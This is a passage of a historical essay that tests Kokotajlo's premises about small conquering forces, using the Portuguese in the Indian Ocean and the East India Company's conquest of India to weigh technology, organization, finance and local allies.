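No epidemic helped the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, and unfamiliar weapons explain little of their success. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, write that the Portuguese in India repeatedly pointed out that Asia was not like America, since the people they fought had firearms and steel swords. Soldiers in western India were using guns by the 1490s, around the time Vasco da Gama found the sea route from Europe. This makes the Portuguese case the fairest test of Kokotajlo's premise that the conquerors had only a modest technical lead.

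### From Diu to Hormuz

After da Gama's return, the Portuguese king sent a fleet to India almost every year. Albuquerque sailed with the eighth fleet in 1506. In 1507 he used about 500 men and six ships to capture Muscat, a port in Oman that belonged to the kingdom of Hormuz.

He did not command the Portuguese in their most important sea battles of these years. In March 1508, at Chaul on the west coast of India, a fleet from Mamluk Egypt joined ships from Kerala and from Diu, a port in Gujarat, and defeated a Portuguese squadron under Lourenço de Almeida. The victors had mostly galleys and other small vessels, but they used their artillery well, and the Portuguese were short of gunpowder. One contemporary account says that gunners from Diu sank Lourenço's ship with a shot at the waterline. His father Francisco, the Portuguese viceroy, defeated the Mamluk fleet off Diu in February 1509. Subrahmanyam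 and Parker think the Mamluks lost because their allies from Diu abandoned them, while some historians have blamed Mamluk inexperience with firearms or naval warfare. Two battles with opposite results within a year suggest that the Portuguese did not yet have an overwhelming advantage.

Albuquerque then took over as governor and attacked Goa, which belonged to Bijapur, a sultanate on the Deccan plateau in south-central India. Timoji, a privateer serving Bijapur's rival Vijayanagara, encouraged the attack and brought 2,000 men. Albuquerque had about 1,600 Portuguese, and they entered the city in February 1510 with little fighting. Bijapur sent perhaps 40,000 men to retake it, and Albuquerque abandoned the city at the end of May. The monsoon kept his fleet in the river until August. In November he returned with 34 ships and about 1,680 Portuguese and stormed Goa against 8,000 to 10,000 defenders.

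Both sides used artillery at Goa, and the Portuguese recovered many guns after they captured the city. An Italian who took part said the Portuguese killed about 2,000 people who resisted, almost all of them Turks and renegade Christians, and that Venetians and Genoese were the most numerous of the Christians. He probably exaggerated, but if he was even partly right, Bijapur could hire the same kind of expertise the Portuguese brought.

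In 1511 Albuquerque captured Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. In March 1513 he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, with 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and 800 soldiers from the Malabar Coast of south-west India. The defenders drove him off and killed at least a hundred of his men. In 1515 he took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

Kokotajlo is wrong that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. As he describes it, the plan was to seize strategic ports so that nobody else could trade in the Indian Ocean. At the end of 1513, Albuquerque had not yet taken Hormuz and had failed to take Aden. According to Scroll.in, the Portuguese never took Aden and did not gain Diu until 1535. By the end of 1513 they had achieved a great deal in a few years, but the Red Sea, one of the main routes they wanted to close, was still open.

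### What was better about Portuguese ships

In 1502 a Portuguese commander, Vicente Sodré, met a fleet of about twenty large ships and seventy small ones off the Malabar Coast. He had five light, handy caravels, three larger carracks and ten small merchantmen. He sent the caravels through the enemy fleet in single file, followed by the carracks. Each caravel had a crew of only thirty but carried four heavy guns low in the hull and lighter ones on deck. The gunners aimed the heavy guns at the waterline and the light ones at masts, rigging and crowded decks. They had measured their powder into bags beforehand so they could reload quickly. Once through, the ships turned round and did it again. The Indian ships fired back with many guns, but these were all small and most of the Portuguese stayed below deck, so the Portuguese came out almost unharmed.

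Sodré was following a policy. In 1500 King Manuel had ordered another commander, Pedro Álvares Cabral, to avoid close combat if he could and to force hostile ships to surrender using only artillery, so that he would lose fewer men. Subrahmanyam and Parker infer from the precision of these orders that the tactics were already familiar. The tactics suited a force that was always outnumbered. If an enemy crew had boarded one of Sodré's caravels, its thirty men would have had to fight hand to hand, but at a distance the size of the enemy crew hardly mattered.

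In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, J. C. Sharman, who studies international relations at Cambridge, lists three advantages of European ships. They carried cannon that could sink a ship, whereas Asian crews used shipboard guns mainly against people. Their hulls, built for the rough North Atlantic, could withstand most of the small guns they faced. The ships could also sail closer to the wind, so their captains could often choose when to fight and when to leave. These advantages depended on one another. A captain who could not keep his distance, or who had no powder, would soon face boarders, and both fleets at Chaul tried to board.

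Much of the Portuguese's equipment was no better than their opponents'. They lost a good deal of their advantage near the shore and in rivers, where Asian and African opponents beat them fairly regularly. On land, they had no general superiority over Indian armies. They also had no monopoly on making guns. Francisco de Almeida warned the king that Venetians and Mamluks in Diu were building ships and galleys, and that they had plenty of timber and metal and the help of excellent craftsmen. In 1513 Albuquerque reported that craftsmen in Goa were making better iron artillery and matchlocks than the Germans were.

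One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought Kokotajlo had underestimated sailing technology. The monsoon winds over the Indian Ocean reverse direction about every six months, and local merchants timed their voyages to have the wind behind them. Portuguese ships had triangular lateen sails, which let them work their way upwind. The reader argued that the Portuguese could therefore move while local navies had to wait for the wind, and could escape into open ocean where nobody would follow. The reader also noted that one ship could carry as much cargo as about 4,000 horses could, so whoever controlled the water could feed a garrison and starve an enemy. Kokotajlo replied that this made him more confident that technology had been necessary.

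The point about supplies is important, and Sharman agrees that the Portuguese could sail closer to the wind. But the reader exaggerated the difference. Sharman notes that Arab, Chinese and other merchants had crossed oceans for centuries, and Albuquerque could not go wherever he liked, since the monsoon trapped him at Goa. The history of the lateen sail is also disputed. An older view is that Arab sailors used it long before 1500. Another account, raised in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, is that the Portuguese introduced it to the Indian Ocean and local sailors adopted it within twenty years. If so, the sail alone could not have kept the Portuguese ahead for long.

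This case also gives less support than Mexico or Peru to the premise that the conquerors used only methods long familiar at home. Subrahmanyam and Parker date the discovery of how to arm full-rigged ships with heavy artillery to the early sixteenth century, about the time of these campaigns. The route to India was also new. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The world that Vasco da Gama built*, Portuguese navigators had spent 60 years working their way down the African coast, and da Gama's voyage depended on what they had learned about ocean winds. This knowledge of the winds counts as an invention in the sense defined earlier. Kokotajlo emphasizes how similar Albuquerque's technology was to his enemies', but Albuquerque could not have reached them by sea without that recent discovery.

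### Forts, allies and passes

A few thousand Portuguese could not patrol an ocean, so they held ports around its edge. By the 1560s they had some fifty, which they governed from Goa. They had copied much of this system from Venice and Genoa and had practised it in Africa and the Atlantic islands. This supports Kokotajlo's view that experience gave them an advantage, although the experience belonged to institutions as well as to commanders.

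The ports and the fleet protected each other. A fort gave crews a safe place to repair their ships, store powder and wait for the right wind, and ships brought the fort food and reinforcements that an army on land could not intercept. Subrahmanyam and Parker consider the European artillery fortress the one military asset that worked everywhere. In December 1570 the sultan of Bijapur besieged Goa with perhaps 100,000 men. The Portuguese began with 650 soldiers and 3,000 militia, but reinforcements by sea raised their force to more than 5,000. The sultan gave up after more than eleven months.

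The Portuguese also needed local allies. The encyclopedia entry *Empire, Portuguese* explains that small principalities shared the Malabar Coast and their rulers competed for trade. Calicut was the strongest port. The ruler of rival Cochin let the Portuguese build a fort there in 1503 in return for protection and customers for his pepper. At Goa, Timoji was as useful to them as the Totonacs later were to Cortés on the Mexican coast, and he too had his own aims.

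The Portuguese made merchant ships in the Indian Ocean buy passes and pay customs duties. They could plunder, capture or sink any ship that lacked a pass. Sharman quotes the historian Michael Pearson, who called this a protection racket because the pass mainly protected merchants from the Portuguese themselves. Merchants in the region knew about piracy, but no state had tried to tax the whole ocean in this way. The Portuguese therefore brought a technique of organization to the region, much as the Spanish brought steel swords to Mexico.

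Such a system can work even if patrols catch few ships. Suppose a merchant has a cargo worth 1,000 gold coins and thinks he has a one-in-twenty chance of losing it to a patrol if he sails without a pass. His expected loss is 50 coins, so he should buy a pass at any lower price. In a narrow strait that his ship has to use, the chance might be one in two, and a pass would be worth up to 500 coins. This is why Albuquerque wanted Malacca, Hormuz and Aden so much.

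Many merchants still avoided paying. The Mappilas, Muslim traders from Kerala, armed their ships and kept up a large trade with Gujarat, the Maldives and the Red Sea. Later in the century, the sultans of Aceh in Sumatra built up a navy and sent spices to the Red Sea via the Maldives. Even so, the king of Portugal received more revenue from spices in 1518 than from all of Portugal.

### Did the Portuguese win by default?

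In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African powers before the late eighteenth century. According to the publisher's summary on the London Review Bookshop site, they won supremacy at sea "by default" because rulers on land were largely indifferent to war and trade there. Elsewhere, the Europeans deferred to stronger states. Sharman's earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, gives some credit to local allies but more to this deference. On his account, the Portuguese found a niche that the great powers had left open and did not conquer an empire.

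He has good evidence that the largest Asian states could have done more at sea. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming China sent expeditions of up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, many times larger than any force Albuquerque commanded, and then stopped. The Mughals, who ruled much of India from the sixteenth century, found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy. One ruler of Gujarat said that wars at sea were merchants' affairs and did not concern the prestige of kings. A ruler in Sri Lanka was content to let the Christians rule the sea as long as he ruled the land.

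*A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, by Macmillan, also says that the Portuguese seized most of their main bases from small, weak states and got Macao from China by bribery and negotiation. Kokotajlo objected in discussion that Malacca had far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque. That is a fair objection if the question is whether a small force can beat a larger one, but Malacca was a city-state, not an empire like that of the Incas.

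Indifference does not fully explain the Portuguese success. The Mamluks sent a fleet from Egypt, and in 1538 the Ottomans sent a larger one to Gujarat, the biggest expedition in the Indian Ocean that century. Bijapur was a substantial power that wanted Goa badly enough to fight for it in 1510, 1512 and 1570. It could put an enormous army outside the city but could not close the harbour, so the Portuguese advantage at sea decided who held the port.

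Other historians take a middle position. In *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Tonio Andrade argues that European technology gave sailors an advantage that could be overcome. He compares the Europeans with two Asian maritime powers, the Zheng family's empire in China and the Ya'rubi dynasty of Oman. The Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698, as Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* notes. This suggests that an Asian state could compete at sea once its rulers decided that naval power was worth the expense. Sharman is probably right that few Asian rulers did. The Portuguese would have had a much harder time if Ming fleets had still been sailing to Africa when the Portuguese arrived.

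### Holding a strait and ruling a state

Sharman does not settle how much power a port can give its owner. *Empires of the Sea* (Strootman, van den Eijnde and van Wijk, 2020) treats maritime empires as a distinct type that aims to control ports, coasts and islands instead of large areas of land. By that standard, the Portuguese did not fail by leaving most of India unconquered, because their aim was to control ports and coasts.

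Whoever holds a chokepoint can block passage or charge for it, which gives him power over anyone who needs the route, including rulers he could never defeat in battle. Horses came to India by sea, for example, and a king whose army depended on imported warhorses had reason to stay on good terms with whoever controlled the ports. But this power shrinks when merchants find another route, as they did through the Maldives, and it hardly affects people who do not trade. By contrast, someone who rules a state can tax its farmers, judge their disputes and conscript their sons. The Portuguese could do this in and around their ports but not in Bijapur or Vijayanagara.

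Whether the Portuguese had a decisive advantage therefore depends on the contest. They usually had one in a gun battle on the open sea, with enough powder. They also had one at Goa, once they could combine ships, walls and local help. They did not have one in the contest that Kokotajlo describes, to exclude everyone else from the trade of the Indian Ocean, and they never came close to one on land in India. The word "modest" in his third premise fits Portuguese military technology only as a whole, which was just a little better than that of their opponents. In the kind of fighting they preferred, it was much better, and they chose an aim that let them do a great deal of that fighting.

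Barnett objected that Albuquerque had taken only trading ports, and Kokotajlo asked why that mattered when Albuquerque had still beaten much larger forces. It matters because what a conqueror captures affects what he can do next. After Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés could turn his Indigenous allies against the neighbouring states. Goa gave Albuquerque a harbour, customs revenue and skilled gunsmiths, but the sultan of Bijapur kept his army. Over half a century, the Portuguese used their earnings from the ports to pay for more ships and forts, but each victory brought them too few soldiers for their conquests to spread inland as Kokotajlo's account of takeover requires.

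## The East India Company: credit, drilled troops and bought allegiance

The East India Company began in India with ships and a few fortified ports, as the Portuguese had, but unlike them it went on to tax tens of millions of people inland and used the money to hire Indian soldiers. By 1818 the only major Indian powers it had not defeated were Hyderabad, which had become its dependent ally, and the Sikh kingdom of Punjab. Its opponents often had the same weapons. Of the conquests in Kokotajlo's argument, this one most strongly supports the idea that a small party can win through organization without inventing anything.

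### From defeat in 1690 to the battle of the Adyar

The Company lost its first war against the Mughal Empire. In 1686, after disputes over customs duties in Bengal, its directors in London sent warships and a few hundred soldiers to force better terms from the emperor Aurangzeb. Mughal troops drove the English out of their trading posts in Bengal, and an admiral in Aurangzeb's service besieged them in Bombay. In 1690 the Company begged for pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees, and Aurangzeb let it resume trading. The military historian Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, calls the Company a minor power in this period and says its opponents repeatedly defeated it.

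The Company already had ocean-going ships, European firearms and investors in London when it lost this war, so these alone cannot explain why it won later. Two things had changed by the 1740s.

One was the breakup of the Mughal Empire, which began within a few years of Aurangzeb's death in 1707. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) distinguishes two kinds of successor state. In rich provinces such as Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, Mughal governors became rulers in all but name. Elsewhere, mostly in poorer and drier country, military commanders took power. The most important were the Marathas of western India and, from 1761, Haidar Ali of Mysore in the south. The commanders had strong armies but little money, so they demanded tribute from the richer but militarily weaker governors. The governors often paid, or hired one commander to protect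 them from another. This created what Roy calls a market for protection, which a foreign company with good soldiers could enter.

The other change was in infantry. In 1746 the French East India Company captured Madras from the English, and the nawab of the surrounding region sent an army of perhaps 10,000 men to take the town. A French officer, Louis Paradis, met them at the Adyar river with about 1,000 men, most of them Indian soldiers whom the French had trained. Paradis's men waded across, fired, charged with bayonets and routed the nawab's army.

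Paradis's men won through equipment and drill. A flintlock musket makes its own spark, so a soldier can load and fire it faster than a matchlock, which he has to light with a smouldering cord. When lines of drilled men fire in turn, some of them always have a loaded musket. The bayonet turns the musket into a short pike, so the same men can also hold off cavalry, the main strength of most Indian armies. The technique was imported from Europe, where armies had used it for decades, and Indian recruits could learn it in months. Both companies were soon raising large numbers of sepoys.

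### Plassey, Buxar and the diwani

In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured Calcutta, the Company's main settlement there. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it early the next year. Siraj had also made enemies of the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in India. In The Hindu's interview *William Dalrymple on 'The Anarchy'* (2019), the historian says the bankers asked the Company to overthrow Siraj and offered Clive £2 million to do it. Clive also made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, who was to replace Siraj as nawab.

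At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, some 900 of them European, and the nawab had about 50,000. Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the nawab's army, kept his troops out of the fighting. After some hours of cannon fire and a rainstorm that soaked his army's gunpowder, the nawab fled. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Since most of the 50,000 never fought, the relative size of the armies is a poor measure of what 3,000 drilled men could do.

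Buxar is a better measure of the Company's troops than Plassey. The Company soon replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who moved his capital away from Calcutta, trained his own army and went to war with the Company over its traders' refusal to pay duties. After losing Bengal, he joined forces with the nawab of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In October 1764 about 7,000 Company troops, most of them sepoys, defeated their army of perhaps 40,000 at Buxar on the Ganges, without the help of a defection on the scale of Mir Jafar's. The nawab of Awadh had even hired European commanders for the campaign at 300 to 1,000 rupees a month, when an ordinary foot soldier might earn eight.

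In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) points out that the grant also burdened the Company with the economic, judicial and military responsibilities of a territorial empire.

The Company got a permanent income, the diwani, only after it had beaten a coalition in open battle. The reader who suggested the Company to Kokotajlo as an example mistakenly described the diwani as a result of Plassey. That earlier victory brought the Company and its officers enormous payments, including £234,000 for Clive, and a nawab who owed them his throne. But the payments would run out, and a nawab could turn against the Company, as Mir Qasim did.

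### How revenue became soldiers

After 1765 the Company's power could grow in a cycle. It used land revenue to pay sepoys, and the sepoys won territory or frightened rulers into paying for protection. Both brought in more revenue, which allowed the Company to borrow more for the next war.

By a rough calculation, a sepoy battalion's annual pay would have taken only 0.3 per cent of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which was about £2.6 million in 1764. If a battalion had 800 sepoys who each earned eight rupees a month, the wage that Tirthankar Roy gives for foot soldiers in Maratha household troops in 1800, their pay would come to 76,800 rupees a year. That is £7,680 at ten rupees to the pound, the rate Kaushik Roy gives.

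The full cost was much higher, because a battalion also needed European officers, muskets, bullocks and supplies. We can estimate it from three of Tirthankar Roy's figures. The Company's revenue in India was about £8 million in 1800, its three main provinces spent 81 per cent of their revenue on the military in 1796–97, and it had about 70,000 soldiers in the 1790s. That is about £93 a soldier a year, or £74,000 for a battalion of 800. This is probably too high for sepoy infantry, since the average includes European troops, cavalry and artillery. Even at this cost, Bengal's revenue in 1764 could have supported nine armies the size of Clive's at Plassey. By 1795 the revenue had risen to £5.8 million, and the increase could have supported 43 more battalions, or about 35,000 men.

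The growth was uneven. Revenue rose little at first, and in 1770 a famine struck Bengal. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* says the famine killed around ten million people and that the Company's control of the grain trade made it worse. The Company soon ran short of money and had to ask the Bank of England for loans.

The table shows how revenue and troops grew in the longer run. Apart from the army of 1857, the figures are Tirthankar Roy's.

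| Period | Company revenue in India | Company troops |
|---|---|---|
| Plassey and Buxar | £3 million (1764) | About 3,000 at Plassey (1757) |
| Wars with Mysore and the Marathas | £8 million (1800) | About 70,000 (1790s); 153,000 (1808) |
| After the last Maratha war | £13 million (1818) | 130,000 (1832) |
| Before and during the sepoy mutiny | £21 million (1853) | More than 250,000 (1857) |

The first troop figure in the table covers one army in the field, while the later ones cover the Company's whole force, so the table exaggerates how fast the army grew. Historians also disagree about the army's size in the early nineteenth century. *A Licence to Print Money* (2019), a review of Dalrymple's book in the Dublin Review of Books, gives 250,000 men. Tirthankar Roy's figure of 153,000 comes from a parliamentary report of 1810 and counts the standing army, so the larger number may include other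 troops.

Borrowing was essential because taxes came in over the year, while a war had to be paid for at once. The Company's interest-bearing debt rose from 120 per cent of its annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. It raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, although credit there cost about twice as much as in England. Indian rulers borrowed in the same market, but in the 1760s the Peshwa, the chief minister who led the Marathas from Poona, was already spending about a third of his net income on debt, compared with a fifth or less for the Company in the 1810s. In the last two Maratha wars, the Maratha states raised money by mortgaging the right to grant land, and so gave up some of the revenue that might have paid for later campaigns.

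Allies could also sustain the cycle. Under a subsidiary alliance, the Company stationed troops in a ruler's territory and the ruler paid for them. Awadh, which had fought the Company at Buxar, paid it about 74 per cent of its revenue for defence in the late 1780s and early 1790s. The payments left Awadh too poor to raise a strong army of its own, and its treaties limited how it could use one. The Company thus used Awadh's money for decades before annexing the state in 1856.

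The Company employed its sepoys individually, and they had no ruler of their own in the war. Most of Cortés's army, by contrast, belonged to Tlaxcala and other states, which could take their soldiers home when they disagreed with him. Many of the Bengal army's sepoys were Brahmin and Rajput peasants from Awadh and Benares, and the Company respected their caste rules so that service would raise their standing. It also rewarded long service, with retirement on half pay after 22 years in Madras and land for invalids and retired men in the Bengal army. Tirthankar Roy found no record of a pension plan in any Indian army. Sepoys still mutinied at Barrackpore in 1824 and across northern India in 1857, but the conquest was complete by the time of the later mutiny.

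### Why other rulers could not raise the same money

Tirthankar Roy estimates that the combined revenue of India's own rulers fell from £38 million around 1707 to between £14 million and £21 million in 1800. Some of the decline came from losing territory to the Company, but Roy argues that the rulers were also losing control of the people who collected their taxes.

A Maratha chief typically received land revenue in return for supplying soldiers, so the state got an army without paying for all of it from the treasury. Tribute from conquered regions supported the system, but it shrank after an Afghan-led coalition defeated the Marathas at Panipat in 1761. As money grew scarcer, the Peshwa had to give his commanders more land and independence, and they sent him less. In battle, each commander also had his own men and income to protect. The eighteenth-century historian Ghulam Husain Khan wrote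 that commanders at Panipat took account only of the troops immediately under them.

Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, who succeeded him in Mysore in 1782, tried to do what the Company did. They centralized tax collection, and Tipu issued detailed rules to make officials deal directly with cultivators. But the village officers who had to carry out these rules held hereditary posts, and the rules are full of threats against them for misconduct. Mysore was also much poorer than Bengal. After the British defeated Tipu in 1799, Mysore's revenue was about £14 per square mile, compared with £52 in Bengal.

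The nawabs of Bengal had ruled the same good land and lost it, so the land cannot be the whole explanation. Tirthankar Roy attributes the rest to a change in the position of the zamindars, the landlords who collected taxes from the peasants. The nawabs had sent armed men to frighten zamindars who fell behind on their payments, but rarely took away their estates. The Company gave zamindars a property right that courts would uphold, and sold the estates of those who failed to pay. It made this system general in the Permanent Settlement of 1793. Bankers and officials bought many of the estates at auction and replaced the armed landowners, and the Company no longer had to bargain with local strongmen for revenue. Roy thinks the whole increase in Bengal's revenue came from taking more from the landlords rather than from better harvests.

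Roy calls the sale of landlords' estates an unprecedented instrument. Property courts, contracts and auctions were all familiar in Britain, but combining them to disarm the landlords of an Indian province was new. The Permanent Settlement was therefore an organizational innovation built largely from British institutions. It also came too late to explain Plassey or Buxar. Roy argues that in the 1750s the Company was engaged in much the same politics as its rivals.

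Roy's evidence is uneven, because the Company had to keep accounts for Parliament, whereas few accounts survive from Indian states. He estimates that the Peshwa received £33 to £42 per square mile in 1780, not very far below Bengal in 1795, but he uses the area of the later Bombay Presidency as a stand-in for the area from which the Peshwa drew revenue. If this is about right, the Marathas had a large income at the height of their power, but it depended on tribute and was difficult to defend in a long war. In the 2013 version of his paper, Roy again explains the Company's success by a combination of factors, including taxable resources and its rivals' strategies.

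### Muskets, rockets and guns that both sides had

The Company's military lead shrank soon after Buxar. Indian rulers bought or made flintlocks, hired European officers and drilled their own infantry. Mahadji Sindhia, the most powerful Maratha chief in the north, built a large force of this kind under Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy. Kaushik Roy notes that Sindhia's artillery followed the Gribeauval system, a French design that made field guns lighter and their parts more uniform. The French army had adopted it only in 1765.

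Mysore had the nearest thing to a new weapon in these wars. People in India had long used rockets, but Mysore's gunners packed the powder into iron tubes, which withstood more pressure than paper or bamboo and made the rockets fly further. The gunners fired these rockets in large numbers at enemy columns. After Mysore's defeat and Tipu's death, British engineers studied captured examples, and the British copied the improvement in the rockets William Congreve developed for their forces. At Sobraon in 1846, the Company fired 24-pounder rockets from tripods at the Sikh army.

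The Company could also lose badly. In January 1779 the Marathas surrounded a Company army marching from Bombay to Poona and forced it to accept humiliating terms at Wadgaon. In September 1780 Haidar Ali and Tipu destroyed a force of more than 3,000 men at Pollilur, near Madras. Dalrymple says the Company was bankrupt by then and its leaders in Bengal were paralysed by a quarrel between the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and his colleague Philip Francis. He thinks Haidar could have expelled the Company by attacking Madras at once while the Marathas advanced in the north.

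The best-documented test of technical parity is the war of 1803, in which the Company fought two Maratha chiefs, Sindhia and the Bhonsle ruler of Nagpur. In *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, a book reviewed by RUSI, Randolf Cooper rejects the idea that superior British technology decided the war. British officers admitted that Maratha artillery was deadly at the siege of Agra. Maratha sepoys were often better soldiers than the Company's, and the guns that burst when fired were often European-made. At Assaye, Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, had well under 10,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Cooper thinks Wellesley won mainly through opportunistic bayonet and cavalry charges, not superior firepower. Wellesley lost more than 1,500 men killed and wounded.

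This supports the premise that the conquerors had only a modest technical lead, at least for the later wars. But in 1746 drilled infantry with flintlocks had a very large advantage over an army unused to them, and some of it remained in 1764. The Company used that advantage to get Bengal, whose revenue kept the Company strong after its opponents had caught up, so drill and muskets needed to give it a lead for only a couple of decades.

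### Buying soldiers and defections

Cooper argues that the Company and the Marathas competed in a "military bazaar", an all-India market for mercenaries, muskets, cannon, horses and elephants. Soldiers trained in European drill could move more easily between armies because they had learned the same commands. A ruler who copied the Company's methods therefore got better infantry, but also officers whose skills the Company could use and whose loyalty it might buy.

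This hurt the Marathas badly in 1803. De Boigne had left Sindhia's service in 1795, and the new ruler, Daulat Rao Sindhia, distrusted de Boigne's successor, Pierre Cuillier-Perron. The Company offered to provide for European officers who left Sindhia's army, and many accepted. Perron himself went over to the British during the campaign. According to Cooper, espionage, bribery and arranged defections finally decided the war. They were also central to Plassey, where the Company gained most from bribing Mir Jafar not to fight.

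Tirthankar Roy notes that Indian manuals on statecraft had recommended intrigue since ancient times, so he rejects the idea that Europeans won because they were unusually good at it. Cooper's explanation does not require the British to have been more cunning, because they could offer money and employment, and a defector could reasonably expect the Company to be able to pay him the following year. Roy's work on revenue helps explain why the Company could afford this strategy.

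Kaushik Roy's explanation is also compatible with theirs. He argues that the Company combined British military institutions with Indian soldiers, animals and methods of supply. This makes it harder to describe the conquest as the victory of one society's techniques over another's. British officers knew how to drill and command a battalion, but they depended on Indians to feed it and move its guns.

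### Bankers and the British state

Dalrymple puts more emphasis on the bankers. He says the Company made its first conquest with the support of the Jagat Seths, and that from the 1780s bankers in Bengal, Benares and Patna consistently backed it against Indian rulers. He says its basic method was to borrow Indian money to train Indian soldiers and fight Indian states. There were never more than 2,000 British traders in India in this period. He also insists that the conquest was corporate violence, carried out for profit, and that later generations in Britain and India remembered it as a story about nations.

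Open Magazine's *Nationalist tropes and imperial assumptions miss the Raj’s real economic impact*, a review of a later book by Tirthankar Roy, describes merchants moving to Calcutta, Bombay and Madras to escape Maratha raids and regional wars. According to the review, the bankers of Benares feared the collapse of the state more than British rule. Roy doubts, however, that the bankers' support was an independent cause of the Company's success. In his 2010 paper he argues that bankers lent to governments whose revenue looked secure, so their support was more a result of the Company's financial strength than a cause of it.

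The order of events suggests that each of them is right about a different period. The Company did not yet have Bengal's revenue in 1757, so that revenue cannot explain the Jagat Seths' offer to Clive. By the 1790s the Company was the safest large borrower in India, and a banker did not need political sympathy to lend to it.

Other historians give more credit to the British state and navy. Barbara and Thomas Metcalf, whom Tirthankar Roy quotes, write that Britain was committed to securing its Indian interests "at all costs". The Company's three main bases were all on or near the coast, so a Maratha or Mysore army could besiege one without cutting it off from the others. After Pollilur, Hastings sent troops and money from Bengal to Madras by sea. In the war of 1803, merchants shipped Bengal rice to Bombay to feed the army there. Indian rulers had no navy that could stop these shipments, and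 the Royal Navy kept France from interrupting them for long. A similar advantage at sea had saved the Portuguese at Goa.

The British government also rescued the Company financially. After the famine, the Company defaulted on payments to the Bank of England, and in 1773 Parliament gave it a large loan in return for some control over its affairs. Dalrymple calls this one of history's first mega-bailouts. Without it, the Company might have collapsed eight years after it received the diwani. The Company was small in India, but it was never quite the self-supporting party that the argument from conquest depends on, because one of the richest states in Europe had reasons not to let it fail.

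State support explains the Company's survival better than its expansion. Most British politicians opposed further conquests for at least thirty years after Plassey, and the Company raised nearly all the money for its wars in India. Britain's general technological superiority explains the expansion even less well. The Week lists armed merchant ships, railways and the telegraph among the reasons the British prevailed. The ships mattered, but India had no working railway or telegraph system until the 1850s, by which time the Company had conquered almost everything it would ever rule.

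### Sixty years without a lasting alliance

Cortés took Tenochtitlan a little over two years after he landed, but the Company needed 61 years to get from Plassey to the end of the last Maratha war in 1818. Its revenue in India rose from £3 million in 1764 to £13 million in 1818, doubling about every 25 years. In 1760 few people could have foreseen an empire, but by 1780 any ruler in India could see that the Company was a dangerous military power, so its rivals had decades to combine against it.

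The Company's rivals did try to unite against it. Three of them fought together at Buxar and lost. Around 1780 the Maratha minister Nana Phadnavis formed an alliance with Mysore and Hyderabad, and Dalrymple thinks the Company would certainly have been defeated if all three had attacked at once. No one can be certain of that, particularly since the Company could still move troops by sea, but the alliance was the best chance its rivals ever had. Hastings made peace with them separately, and in the next war against Mysore, from 1790 to 1792, the Marathas and Hyderabad fought on the Company's side.

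Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, examine the negotiations before the war of 1790 and conclude that the Company's allies understood the long-term danger. Historians have usually put the allies' decision to join the Company down to short-sightedness. Oak and Swamy argue that Pitt's India Act, which Parliament passed in 1784 to restrict unprovoked wars by the Company, helped it find allies because it made the Company's promises more believable and let other rulers join without expecting to be its next victims.

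The Company still sought alliances against Mysore after the Act. According to *History Of Tipu Sultan*, the acting governor-general offered in February 1786 to help the Marathas and Hyderabad in a war against Mysore, and his successor, Lord Cornwallis, tried to form a coalition with them against Tipu in October 1787. But Cornwallis did not go to war until Tipu had attacked Travancore, a Company ally, at the end of 1789, so other rulers could see that the law had some effect on him.

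The Marathas and Hyderabad also had reasons to fear Tipu. He had seized a town from the Marathas and demanded territory from Hyderabad, and in 1786 they had already formed an alliance to divide his lands. A British despatch from the war, printed in The Gazette, calls him an object of "the utmost Terror" to his neighbours. The British had reason to exaggerate, but the 1786 alliance suggests that the fear was real. For Hyderabad, a victory over Mysore meant land and a weaker neighbour, while a victory over the Company would have left it facing Tipu and the Marathas without a protector. Each ruler could act sensibly in this war and still leave the Company stronger for the next one.

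The reassurance that Oak and Swamy describe did not last. In 1798 a more aggressive governor-general, Richard Wellesley, arrived in India, and the next year the Company killed Tipu and took much of his territory. In 1802 Holkar, a rival Maratha chief, drove the Peshwa out of Poona, and the Peshwa accepted Company troops in return for its protection. Sindhia and the Bhonsle ruler went to war with the Company over this in 1803. Holkar stayed out of that war and fought the Company in 1804, after the other two had made peace.

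## Wars that new inventions decided and wars they did not

By 1839 the East India Company had conquered most of India with muskets and cannon that its rivals could buy or copy. That year a shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, launched an iron steam warship for the Company called the *Nemesis*. No Asian state had anything like it, and within two years British sailors were using it to attack forts and war junks in southern China, along a channel that no European ship had entered before.

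Kokotajlo's second premise, that the conquerors used tools and methods already familiar at home, holds for most of what Cortés, Pizarro and the Company did. Their success shows that a small force can sometimes win without inventing anything, but not how often. New devices seem to have decided several nineteenth-century wars.

### Steam, quinine and machine guns

The historian Daniel Headrick has made the best-known case for the importance of invention. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), he complained that historians had written at length about why Europeans wanted colonies but had taken it for granted that they could conquer them. In the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010), he cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914, which means they gained more land in those 114 years than in all the centuries before. Headrick thinks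 they could not have done it without steamboats, new medicines and better firearms.

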